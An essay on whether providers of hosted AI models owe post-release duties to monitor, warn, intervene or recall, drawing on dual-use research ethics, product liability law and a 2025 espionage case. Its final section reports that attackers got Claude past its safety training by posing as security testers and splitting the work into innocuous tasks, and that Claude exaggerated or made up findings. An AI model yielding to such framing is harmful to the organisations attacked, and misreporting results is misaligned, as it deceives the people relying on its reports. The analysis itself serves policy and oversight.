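# Continuing custody and the duty of AI developers to monitor deployed systems

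## Publishing a finding and hosting a model

Continuing custody is the information, access and control that the maker of something keeps after other people begin to use it. A scientist who publishes a paper keeps almost none, because they cannot tell which readers mean harm and cannot stop them. A company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own computers keeps a great deal. It can often see what customers do with the model, and it can change the model, close a customer's account or switch the model off. Whether that power brings duties, and which ones, is unsettled in both ethics and law. Research ethics is a natural place to start, because scientists have long worried about what other people might do with their discoveries. But scientists mostly had to decide whether to publish, while a company that hosts a model also has decisions to make while people are using it.

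### Models, weights and hosting

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers (billions, in a large language model) that the developer's computers adjust little by little during training. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough hardware can run the model without others knowing. A model is called open-weight when its developer puts this file on the internet for anyone to download.

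A developer can instead host the model, keeping the weights on servers it controls. People then use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020, and most of the well-known chatbots now work like this. Since every request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can keep a record of it. The provider can also put a new version of the model behind the same API overnight, updating it for every customer.

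A provider cannot see or control everything. When a business builds its own product on the API, the provider receives the business's requests and may know nothing about the person who typed them. The provider also has custody only of the model, so it has no more control over an answer that has reached a user's screen than a publisher has over a printed page.

### The dual-use dilemma

The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid give the standard account of the dual-use dilemma in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). They describe it as the choice facing someone whose research could do good but could also do harm in other hands. One of their examples is an Australian project to control plagues of mice. The researchers were trying to make mice infertile but unexpectedly produced a much deadlier mouse virus, a result that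 a terrorist might learn from.

Miller and Selgelid write that a well-meaning researcher faces a dilemma because of "the potential actions of others". They distinguish the original users of a piece of research from its secondary users, who put it to a purpose the researcher never intended. They also divide the path from research to disaster into three steps: the research yields something dangerous; a hostile government, a terrorist group or a lone individual turns it into a weapon; and the weapon makes people ill or kills them. Scientists are the best judges of whether the first step will happen, security experts of whether the second will, and public health experts of how many people would suffer in the third. The researcher's part ends before the third-party wrongdoer (a person other than the maker who freely chooses to use the maker's work for harm) has done anything.

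So the researcher has to forecast. Miller and Selgelid give a crude formula for the danger of a research programme:

danger = *p* × *d*

where *p* is the probability of the bad outcome and *d* is how bad it would be, in lives lost for instance. The researcher, or whoever oversees the research, weighs the result against the expected benefits. Miller and Selgelid don't put much trust in the number. Nobody working on infertility in mice could realistically have predicted what came out, they point out, and terrorists and security services respond to one another, which shifts the odds. Still, a forecast is what the researcher has to go on, and better information may arrive only when it is too late to use.

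This view of the problem has lasted. In 2014, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quoted Miller and Selgelid's definition as typical of the field. In 2025, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* still described the dilemma as beginning when other people repurpose the researcher's knowledge.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known test of these ideas began in 2011 with two unpublished manuscripts. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. The teams wanted to find out whether the virus could ever adapt to spread between mammals.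 The answer was important for pandemic preparation, but it could conceivably also be useful to someone who wanted to start a pandemic.

The US government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but omit the methods and details that would let somebody repeat the work. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints an official statement in which board members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice was not binding, but the editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider it if flu researchers and health officials with a real need could still get the full details. In January the two teams and other leading flu researchers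 announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

In February 2012, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that there was no workable way to send the redacted details to legitimate laboratories around the world while keeping them from everyone else. The methods were also not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. In March the board met again to read revised manuscripts. This time it unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and after some clarifications it backed full publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

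Both sides of the split applied the same test. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority held that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that anyone could put them to good use soon. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* quotes one of the six, Michael Osterholm, who complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions. On April 20, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

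The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) sorts the options for communicating sensitive research by whether an author or editor alters a paper's content, timing or distribution. In rare cases the right decision is not to communicate the work at all. Governments could also classify research, and Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted that export controls might affect publication too. Miller and Selgelid's longer list includes licences for laboratories, security checks on staff, compulsory training and committees to vet proposals, grouped into five packages that range from leaving scientists alone to imposing the tightest restrictions.

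All of these work before release. The research pause lasted about a year and continued after publication, but it stopped only new experiments and did not affect the two papers. The board asked for repeated review over the whole life of a project, by which it meant the period from the first idea to the communication of results. Journal editors had already set a rule in a 2003 joint statement. According to Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, the statement held that a paper whose likely harm outweighs its benefit should be "modified or not published". One could call this the publish-or-withhold framing, in which the responsible decision about risky work is made once, before release.

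After publication, authors can correct a paper, retract it, or warn people about it. A correction fixes a mistake and a retraction withdraws a finding as unreliable, so neither helps much when a finding is dangerous because it is right. Readers keep their copies and their understanding of the finding, and a retraction may well attract new readers. A warning is more useful, but authors don't know which of several thousand readers is planning to misuse the finding. They can only alert health or security officials that a method exists and that they should prepare for it.

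### What custody adds

Custody has three parts, taken from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's account of the "proximity" between sellers and the products they have sold. Information is what the maker can learn about how people use the thing. Access is being able to reach the thing or its user, for example with a message or an update. Control is being able to change what the thing does, limit who may use it, or stop it. An author loses nearly all of this on publishing a finding, while the provider of a hosted model keeps much of each part for as long as the model runs.

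A maker may also have one part without the others, or have them only for a while. UK Biobank holds health data on half a million volunteers and decides which researchers may use it. According to *Consent and its discontents*, the biobank's power over misuse comes when it approves access. That is more control than an author has, but the biobank still exercises it before researchers use the data.

Hosting also provides a middle option that the flu dispute lacked. The board's draft report complained that decisions about distribution were "binary", with no mechanism between open publication and heavy restriction. Miller and Selgelid had argued in 2007 that a good response to a dilemma is often to design a third option, and they suggested releasing a finding in a form that readers could not replicate. This proved hopeless for a paper, because anyone who can use the knowledge also has it, but millions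 of people can use a hosted model without holding its weights.

Miller and Selgelid come close to the hosted case in one passage, on companies that make genetic material to order. They suggest that the law should require such a company to report any request involving the genome of an organism suitable for use in a weapon of mass destruction. The company would have this duty because it sees each order before filling it, regardless of whether anyone should have published the genome.

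### The argument for a duty to act

The case for saying that a provider of a hosted model has duties after release runs roughly like this:

1. The provider can see the harm that a user is doing with the model, or could see it at reasonable cost.
2. The provider can stop it.
3. The provider's own machines compute each harmful output at the time of the harm, so its contribution is not over when the wrongdoer acts.
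4. The cost of acting, to the provider and to everyone else, is tolerable.
5. Therefore the provider has a duty to act.

The step to the conclusion requires only a fairly modest moral principle, that people ought to stop contributing to a serious wrong if they can do so without undue sacrifice. However, every premise can be disputed.

A provider could see the harm only by looking for it, which means having people or software read what a very large number of users have typed, some of it private. Any detection system will also flag some harmless users or conversations as dangerous. Most of the burden of monitoring therefore falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and a fair estimate of how much monitoring is tolerable has to include that burden.

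The claim that the provider can stop the harm is strictly true only of the provider's own part in it. A user who loses one account may open another, go to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Scientists have a version of this excuse (if I don't publish it, someone else will), and the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas gives three replies to it in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). Individual scientists can sometimes slow things down, as they did in the flu pause, which held for a year although any of those who agreed to it could have broken it. Small delays can add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. And even a person whose own contribution makes no difference may have a reason not to join a group that does wrong together, which is how many people think about their carbon footprint. Much of this applies to providers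 too. A delay may matter a lot to the intended victim of a crime, and a company has as much reason as a scientist to stay out of a collective wrong.

The claim about the provider's machines is what most distinguishes the argument from an ordinary duty to rescue. A passer-by who sees a mugging has contributed nothing to it. A provider whose servers are writing a fraudster's letters is contributing, knowingly or not, and people are usually morally required to give up more to stop doing harm than to prevent harm by strangers. But the claim is true only in some cases. When someone uses a hosted model to make a degrading picture of a neighbour, or to break into a computer network step by step, the harm occurs as the model runs, so stopping the model stops the harm. When someone asks a question in March and acts on the answer in June, the machines finished their part in March. The provider is then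 in much the same position as someone who has published a paper, except that it may still have a record of who asked.

### Four duties

"A duty to act" is also vague, since it could mean at least four things. A duty to monitor requires the provider to look for misuse or malfunction, not only to act on what it happens to learn. A duty to intervene requires the provider to restrict a user, a feature or a use once it knows of harm or has good reason to expect it. A duty to warn requires the provider to tell users, possible victims or the authorities of a danger. A duty to recall requires the provider to withdraw or replace a system that people are already using.

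Someone could accept one of these duties and reject the others, because they rest on different powers and burden different people. Monitoring and warning require information, while intervention and recall require control. Closing a fraudster's account affects that one user, and the provider can reopen it if it made a mistake. Giving a name to the police is more serious, because officers may visit an innocent person if what looked like a plan was a draft of a short story. A recall takes the model away from everybody, including people who depended on it and did no harm. The duty to monitor matters especially because without it a provider could avoid the other three by choosing not to look for problems.

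Each of them can be a moral duty, a legal duty, both or neither. Miller and Selgelid insist on the distinction between moral and legal duties. Criminal law often follows morality (murder is a crime because people think it wrong), but Miller and Selgelid deny that the law should forbid every practice that is rightly thought immoral. One practical reason for restraint is that a provider penalized for every warning it fails to give has a strong incentive to report far too many people. A statute can also create duties that nobody had before, such as a deadline for filing a report. If the five-step argument works, it establishes a moral duty, but a court or a parliament would still need separate reasons to enforce it.

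### Leaving misuse to others

Many scientists have held that misuse of their research is other people's responsibility. On this view, which Douglas calls scientific isolationism, researchers may decide what to study and publish without judging the ethics of how people are likely to use the results. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, saying that when something is "technically sweet" you go ahead with it and argue about it afterwards.

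Douglas starts with a presumption against the view that scientists may ignore how their findings will be used. Most people think that a company selling weapons, or household chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs, should consider what its customers may do with them, and scientific knowledge is a tool like any other. He argues that the value of knowledge for its own sake can't overcome this presumption, because it would have to outweigh everything else. Uncertainty about future uses is a difficulty, but governments face as much of it when they approve arms sales to rebels in a civil war, and nobody concludes that they may ignore how the weapons are likely to be used.

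He thinks the most promising defence is the division of moral labour, the idea that a society sometimes does better by giving different moral tasks to different people. A defence lawyer fights for the client and leaves it to the wider legal system to produce just verdicts. Similarly, scientists might pursue the truth and leave misuse to governments and expert agencies. This would avoid duplicating work, give each task to whoever is best placed to do it, and allow a central agency to assess whole classes of research at once.

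Even so, Douglas thinks the defence excuses scientists only in ordinary cases. It describes an ideal in which everyone does their share, and he doubts that regulators were doing theirs. Research ethics committees, for instance, generally had no instructions to consider misuse. And under the best arrangement, scientists would surely still have to make a quick check when the risk was clear and severe, as it is in the cases that raise the dual-use dilemma. Such checks would be rare and take little effort.

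The defence is weaker still for the provider of a hosted model, because the reasons behind it now favour giving the work to the provider. Requests arrive at the provider's servers, so an outside agency could watch for misuse only by getting the same records from the provider and going through them a second time. The provider also has economies of scale, since one monitoring system can cover every customer. It faces less uncertainty than an author does, because it can see what a user is asking for today instead of guessing what readers might do someday.

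Recent writing on dual use has shifted its focus towards who is in a position to act. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans points out that a flu paper leads to a vaccine only if manufacturers, regulators, doctors and many others play their parts. He concludes in *Dual-use decision making* (2015) that nobody can judge the uses of research without looking at these later actors. Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (May 2026), wants ethicists to spend less time on what researchers intended and more on who can notice a risk and what they can do about it, including after harm has emerged. He adds that no single actor can claim full control once knowledge moves from one setting to another. A provider doesn't have full control either, but it has far more than anyone in the flu dispute had after June 2012.

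That doesn't make the provider the best party to do everything. Selgelid doubted that scientists should judge the security risks of their own papers. They lack the training and have no access to classified intelligence, and their careers depend on publishing. He also distrusted government censors, who know too little science and lean towards security. A provider has weaknesses much like the scientists'. It sees what a person typed, but it may not know whether the person has the means to carry out a threat or has made one before, which the police may know. It also earns money from the accounts it would have to close. Douglas's idea therefore applies here mainly as a way of dividing the work. The provider could look for misuse and stop contributing to it, and public authorities could decide whether a person is dangerous and what to do about it. His caveat about the ideal also applies. If no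 authority is ready to receive a warning, or the law doesn't say when to give one, the provider cannot use somebody else's share of the work as a reason to do less.

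## Cars and other products that makers can reach after sale

Courts have spent more than a century dividing this sort of work between manufacturers, their customers and government agencies. They have done so through product liability law, which decides when a maker or seller must compensate someone injured by a product. For most of that time, judges could assume that a maker could not follow a product after selling it. Smith's *Planning for the Obsolescence of Technologies Not Yet Invented* quotes a General Motors engineer who testified in *MacPherson v. Buick*, the most famous early case about a car, that the only way to learn how cars performed on the road was "to go over the complaint correspondence".

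In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only the business that had sold them the product, because courts required a contract between the two, so a driver who had bought a car from a dealer could not sue its manufacturer. *MacPherson*, a 1916 New York case, ended that requirement for careless manufacture. By the middle of the twentieth century, courts were holding makers liable for some defects even when they had taken every reasonable care, a rule known as strict liability. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) interprets these changes as responses to technology, first to the car and then to mass production.

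The changes let more people sue, but courts continued to judge a product as it was when it left the seller. The standard American summary of the case law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many judges follow although it doesn't bind them. Its definition of a defect, set out in Open Casebook, is based on the product's manufacture, design and instructions "at the time of sale or distribution". A car that was reasonably safe in 1990 doesn't become defective in 2005 because engineers have since invented something better. This makes some sense, because once the car is sold, its owner decides how to drive it and when to have the brakes checked.

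### Warnings and recalls

Section 10 of the *Restatement* makes an exception for warnings. A seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, reproduces the conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a substantial risk that the product will hurt people or damage property, and the seller is aware of it or ought to be.
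2. The seller can identify the people who might receive a warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

The drafters wanted to keep the duty small. They wrote in their comments that constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome and that warnings after sale are "invariably costly". That was reasonable for a lawnmower in 1998, when the maker might have had some warranty cards but not known who had bought the machine second-hand.

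Smith cites a count of more than thirty states that have adopted some version of duties after sale. Bexis (2024), a legal blogger who writes from the defence side, lists Illinois among the states that reject a duty to warn after sale. Where a state's courts have never ruled on the question, a federal judge may have to guess how they would rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held that a lack of local precedent did not necessarily rule the claim out.

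Recall is treated differently. Under section 11, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has chosen to start one. Even then, it is liable only if it carries out the recall unreasonably. A company under no such order can therefore avoid this particular claim by never starting a recall, but may be liable if it starts one and handles it badly. The drafters included voluntary recalls so that a firm wouldn't get an easier standard by acting just before a regulator would have forced it to.

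Bexis goes through the states one by one and finds that courts have refused a wider duty for forklifts, toasters, motorcycle helmets, baby swings and many other products. The judges give two main reasons. The first is cost, because a maker that had to recall its older models after every safety improvement would pay heavily for making new ones safer. The second is competence, because a recall deprives everybody of the product, and an agency can gather data on the consequences that a jury deciding one person's injury will never see. In *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), New York's highest court added that the plaintiff, who wanted a duty to recall a lift, was relying on the same faults that should have kept it off the market, and that the ordinary claim for a defective design already covered them.

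### The German duty to keep watching

German law requires more of a maker after the sale. Its courts have developed a duty of product observation (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*) from general tort law, which covers wrongs for which one private party can sue another. A manufacturer must follow how its product behaves in use, by looking for reports of danger as well as collecting complaints, and must respond to what it finds, often with a warning. Monitoring is thus a separate obligation under German law, whereas the test under Section 10 is what a seller should have known.

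In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty in a case about a rider who had died in a crash on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. The court held that a manufacturer's duty to observe could cover other firms' accessories, particularly those that the motorcycle was built to take. A maker may therefore have to watch for dangers that appear only when customers combine its product with something it neither made nor sold. *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* (Klinger 1998), a doctoral thesis on the extension, considers whether the extension's legal basis could lie in a principle drawn from German statutes on medicines and medical devices.

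### Smith's argument from proximity

Smith wrote mainly about cars, when Tesla was already tracking and updating its vehicles remotely. He argues that makers now keep the information, access and control they once lost at the sale, and that courts may therefore come to expect more of them. The information, access and control can each concern the product, its user or how it is used. For example, a carmaker might notice odd braking patterns, have a subscriber's contact details and be able to restrict an automated driving feature to certain roads.

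His argument relies on ordinary principles of negligence. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. A maker with more information about its products can foresee more harms, and one with more access and control can prevent them more easily. A maker's duties can therefore grow without any new legal rule.

Section 10 is the easiest rule to apply here. A company that already monitors its products can hardly say that monitoring is too burdensome. It can identify its users from subscriptions and licence agreements. It can often put a message on the product's screen, and sending that message to a million screens costs little more than sending it to one. Smith concedes that finding everyone at risk may still be expensive, but that doesn't excuse a company from warning the people who are easier to reach.

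He is more cautious about a duty to update, which for him covers both recalls and retrofits. He thinks it could arise in two ways. An update or a renewed subscription might count as another sale, in which case a court could judge the software by what the company knew at that point instead of what it knew when the customer first bought the device. Or a continuing relationship between maker and customer might create the duty directly. The three leading American cases for the duty all concern aircraft, whose manufacturers continue to advise owners about maintenance and operation. A scholar who opposes the duty drew three requirements from the case law: a danger so unusual that a warning won't protect people, an ability to locate the owners, and an ability to regain control of the product. Connected products make the last two much easier to meet.

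Courts have mostly not followed Smith on recalls. Bexis cites a December 2025 federal ruling, in a case against Subaru in Alaska, that again found no duty to recall. But some of these refusals are qualified. Bexis includes *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), in which the Michigan Supreme Court declined to impose the duty, but Smith quotes the court's qualification, "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". The case for a controlling relationship is stronger for a company that can change its product at any time than it was for a maker of industrial machinery in 1995.

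Smith also acknowledges that his proposal could discourage manufacturers from making products updatable, since updatable products would bring a duty to pay for research, testing and updates. He answers that leaving out the ability to update might itself come to count as a defective design.

### When the customer is the danger

Those duties mostly concern products that are dangerous in themselves. Smith addresses harm by third parties through negligent enabling, a group of claims against people who created the conditions for someone else's wrongdoing. The best established of these claims is negligent entrustment. A person who lends a car to a friend they know to be drunk may have to compensate a pedestrian the friend hits, because the lender had the power to refuse. A seller usually gives up that power in an outright sale, so the sale is less likely to count as entrustment. Smith suggests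 that a company that keeps control through a subscription might have to deny access to people who are clearly unfit to use the product.

Two of his examples show how far courts have extended the duty of care. In one, a woman paid for a relative's car although she knew he was an alcoholic who could not lawfully drive. In the other, filling station employees pumped petrol for a visibly drunk driver. Courts held that both the woman and the station owed a duty to the people later hurt in crashes.

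In both cases somebody actually knew about the driver, but it is harder to say what a company knows. Smith imagines a credit card company approving a customer's fuel purchase. The customer spent $60 in a tavern ten minutes earlier, makes regular payments to an alcohol treatment centre, has just mistyped a ZIP code three times and is posting incoherently about driving. All of this is in the company's systems, but no employee has put it together. Criminal courts have sometimes added up what different employees know and attributed the total to the company. In a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness, a deliberate step to avoid confirming a strong suspicion, as equivalent to knowledge. Smith thinks courts could extend either idea to negligence. He accepts that a company may have good reasons, such as privacy, not to collect or analyse data, so declining to look is only sometimes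 wilful blindness.

The card company's position is close to that of a hosted model's provider, which may hold a worrying conversation that no one has read. Negligent enabling is therefore awkward for the duty to monitor, because a provider with specific grounds for suspicion can't safely ignore them, but one that never built a system to detect such grounds may be better off in court than one that did.

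### Liability as a reason to keep control

Smith then argues the reverse, that legal uncertainty can lead companies to keep control of their products. New products bring such uncertainty, and companies dislike it because it is hard to price or insure. A company might lease a device for three years and then disable it, so that it never has to defend a twenty-year-old machine in court. (General Motors leased its first modern electric car to Californians in the late 1990s, then took many of the cars back and crushed them.) It might sell a risky feature by subscription and restrict it as problems appear, or it might keep the product and sell a service instead. Each choice gives the company more information and control, which may enlarge its duties and so give it a reason to want still more control, in what Smith calls a spiral.

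The spiral leads toward products that customers never take possession of, and a hosted model starts out that way. Liability may not be why AI companies chose hosting, since they also have commercial reasons to keep valuable weights to themselves. But because they keep possession of the model, more liability could lead them to record more, keep the records longer and impose more restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong.

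Makers can also use their access to a product after sale for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted some books from customers' Kindle e-readers, including George Orwell's *1984*, because the digital editions were unauthorized. A shop that had sold a pirated paperback could not have entered the buyer's house to take it back. Smith notes that Amazon effectively admitted afterwards that deleting the books was a bad idea. The books were not dangerous, but customers would have welcomed the remote deletion of a file that made the device catch fire.

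In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) examines injuries caused by what she calls remote interference, in which a company alters or deactivates a physical device from a distance. Her main example is the starter-interrupt device, which lets a lender immobilize a car within days of a missed payment. Drivers have reported being unable to take a child to the emergency room, and some cars have shut down while idling at an intersection. Repossession used to be slower and more expensive for lenders, which gave borrowers time to negotiate.

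Crootof objects that companies can act on people's property at almost no cost while contracts protect them from the consequences. Customers sign away many of their remedies and may find it hard to sue over interference they agreed was possible. She proposes limits on these contract terms and an implied warranty that any interference will be reasonable. She doesn't want companies to stop sending updates, such as the one Tesla sent in 2018 that shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by 19 feet.

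Smith worries about makers who fail to use their power over products they have sold, and Crootof about makers who use it carelessly, but a single duty of reasonable care could cover both. Under that duty, the provider of a hosted model would have to consider how restricting or withdrawing it would affect the people who rely on it. If a hospital has built its appointment system on the model, for example, the provider should consider the effect on the hospital before withdrawing the model overnight.

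### Section 10 and a hosted model

Suppose a provider finds that, after very long conversations, its chatbot sometimes encourages users who are considering suicide to go through with it. If section 10 applies to chatbots at all, does the provider have a duty to warn?

The first condition, knowledge of a substantial risk, is probably met once the provider has made the finding. It might be met earlier, because a court could decide that the provider, which holds the conversations, should have examined some of them. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a host can keep monitoring and correcting a model's behaviour after release, which makes ignorance harder to excuse.

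The condition fits less well when the danger comes from a user's plans, because section 10 is about risks that the product poses. Sharkey would extend it to such cases, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could have to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn or build safeguards if it learned that people were adapting the generator to produce sexual images of children. But *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that needed the asbestos parts to work, and an image generator doesn't need criminal users to work. The case is closer to the Honda decision than to cases of fraud or murder, and it would apply most naturally to a model that becomes dangerous when a customer connects it to other software.

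On the second condition, a provider can usually identify its account holders. It could reach people who use the model through another company's app by passing the warning to that company. Someone a user might harm is harder to identify, unless the user names or describes them. The provider must also be able to assume that people are unaware of the danger. A notice under the chat box that the model makes mistakes doesn't tell anyone that its behaviour gets worse after several hours.

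A hosted model differs from the lawnmower most in communication, because the provider can show a message inside the conversation at the moment of danger. But the third condition also requires that people can act on the warning, and someone in a suicidal crisis or a delusion may not be able to. When an unattended program calls the API, no one will see the warning. In such cases, changing the model protects people better than warning them.

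The fourth condition compares the risk with the burden. Sending the message is nearly free, so most of the burden lies in finding out whom to warn, and much of it falls on users whose conversations the provider must examine. Smith notices this problem when he says that the burden has decreased "at least to the extent" that courts leave effects on privacy out of the calculation, but courts should include those effects. A notice to all users about a known fault would easily meet the condition because it needs no new monitoring, while searching private conversations for people to warn would need a much more serious danger to justify it.

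Section 11 protects the provider more than its reasons justify. The provider would have no duty to recall a model unless a government ordered a recall or the provider began one itself. The argument that recalls are too costly largely fails when a company can replace every copy of a product by changing the software on its own servers. The argument that courts lack the competence to order recalls still holds, because a judge hearing one family's case is badly placed to decide whether millions of people should lose a model. But a court may be able to avoid the recall question. Customers of a hosted model receive something new each time they use it, so a court that accepted Smith's point about repeated sales could ask whether the model was defective on the day of the injury.

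### Product, service or speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Sections 10 and 11 apply to businesses that sell or distribute products, and courts have traditionally kept services out of product liability. They did so largely to protect professionals such as doctors, accountants and architects, who are liable for carelessness but don't guarantee results. One California court defined a product as a physical article that results from a manufacturing process, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits neither definition. Sharkey would ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. That explains why one might want product liability for AI, but it is a strange definition of a product, since a badly run bank can also cause widespread harm.

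Another objection is based on free speech. A chatbot produces words, and American courts have been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms.

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling let most of the case proceed, but it doesn't bind other courts. The judge was also deciding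 a motion to dismiss, which meant taking Garcia's allegations as true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

US courts have ruled differently on whether other software is a product, and the question remains open. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who did the same in 2023 for certain design features of social media platforms. A California state judge decided in 2023 that the platforms were not products, but still allowed negligence claims against them to proceed. The European Union has settled the question by counting software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive.

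The California state ruling suggests that the label may matter less than the argument over it implies. Ramakrishnan makes the fullest case for relying on negligence, which applies to anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, whatever the law calls the thing they supply. He argues that product liability should at most supplement negligence. A developer can cause harm without selling or distributing anything, for instance by guarding its weights so badly that a criminal steals them or by using a dangerous model internally. Product liability also focuses on the finished product and the consumer's interests, while negligence lets a jury examine the developer's procedures and their effect on everyone. Negligence suits duties after release particularly well because monitoring and responding to reports are procedures.

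He opposes strict liability for misuse because a developer captures only part of the benefit of a widely useful model. A developer that had to pay for every crime users committed with its model might withhold abilities that do far more good than harm. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had been careless.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps. It usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a company's malfunctioning AI sales agent might recover nothing. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release AI agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove what a developer did wrong internally. He would let a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a child towards suicide, get a case to a jury without further evidence of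 carelessness.

Sharkey expects liability to bring out information, as it has with medicines, where the threat of lawsuits encourages manufacturers to keep studying a drug after its approval. Ramakrishnan is less hopeful that lawsuits will make companies look for dangers, because evidence of a danger also helps plaintiffs prove their case and can expose a company to punitive damages. Regulators require makers of many other dangerous products to test and disclose regardless, but he finds little equivalent for AI.

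The same incentive can reverse Smith's spiral. A host's logs may be enough to prove that a criminal used its model, but if he downloaded the weights, his victims may never be able to show which model he used. Liability could therefore encourage a developer to give up control by releasing its weights. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury might find the release itself careless, but Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the event aren't enough and calls for regulation before release. The German approach to monitoring also has an advantage over section 10, because a maker with an independent duty to observe its product can't improve its position by choosing to know less.

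## The espionage campaign found in Claude accounts in 2025: what monitoring involves

Some AI companies already do much of what a duty to observe would require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Threat Intelligence team that investigates misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for having a model write and run software. It turned out to be an espionage operation against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

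The attackers told Claude it was helping to test an organization's defences and broke the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate, and shared its findings with the authorities. It then improved its detection of cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that might catch automated attacks earlier.

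### What outsiders could check

Security researchers soon complained that they couldn't verify much of this. Anthropic didn't name any victims or publish any of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other defenders could have searched for in their own networks. It expressed high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group but didn't publish the evidence.

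The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not explain what counts as a unit of work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but the person used those minutes to approve the attack. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak in its plain-language summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

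Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and advised security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it made some embarrassing admissions, including that the attackers had persuaded Claude to act against its safety training. It also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings to the attackers and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work.

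The complaint came up again a year later, when The National (2026) quoted an X user who objected that Anthropic's latest claims "cannot be verified". The user was reacting to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which partly answers the criticism. It includes a section of technical traces for a Russian espionage group, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. But a host is often the only party that can see the misuse, so outsiders will usually depend on the host to learn how well it searched.

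In the 2025 case, each target could in principle have found the intruder in its own network, but it couldn't have seen that the same intruder was attacking 29 other organizations, or read the instructions behind the attack. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so the traces may have looked much like those of any other break-in. Anthropic had the instructions, Claude's replies and the identities of the targets in one place.

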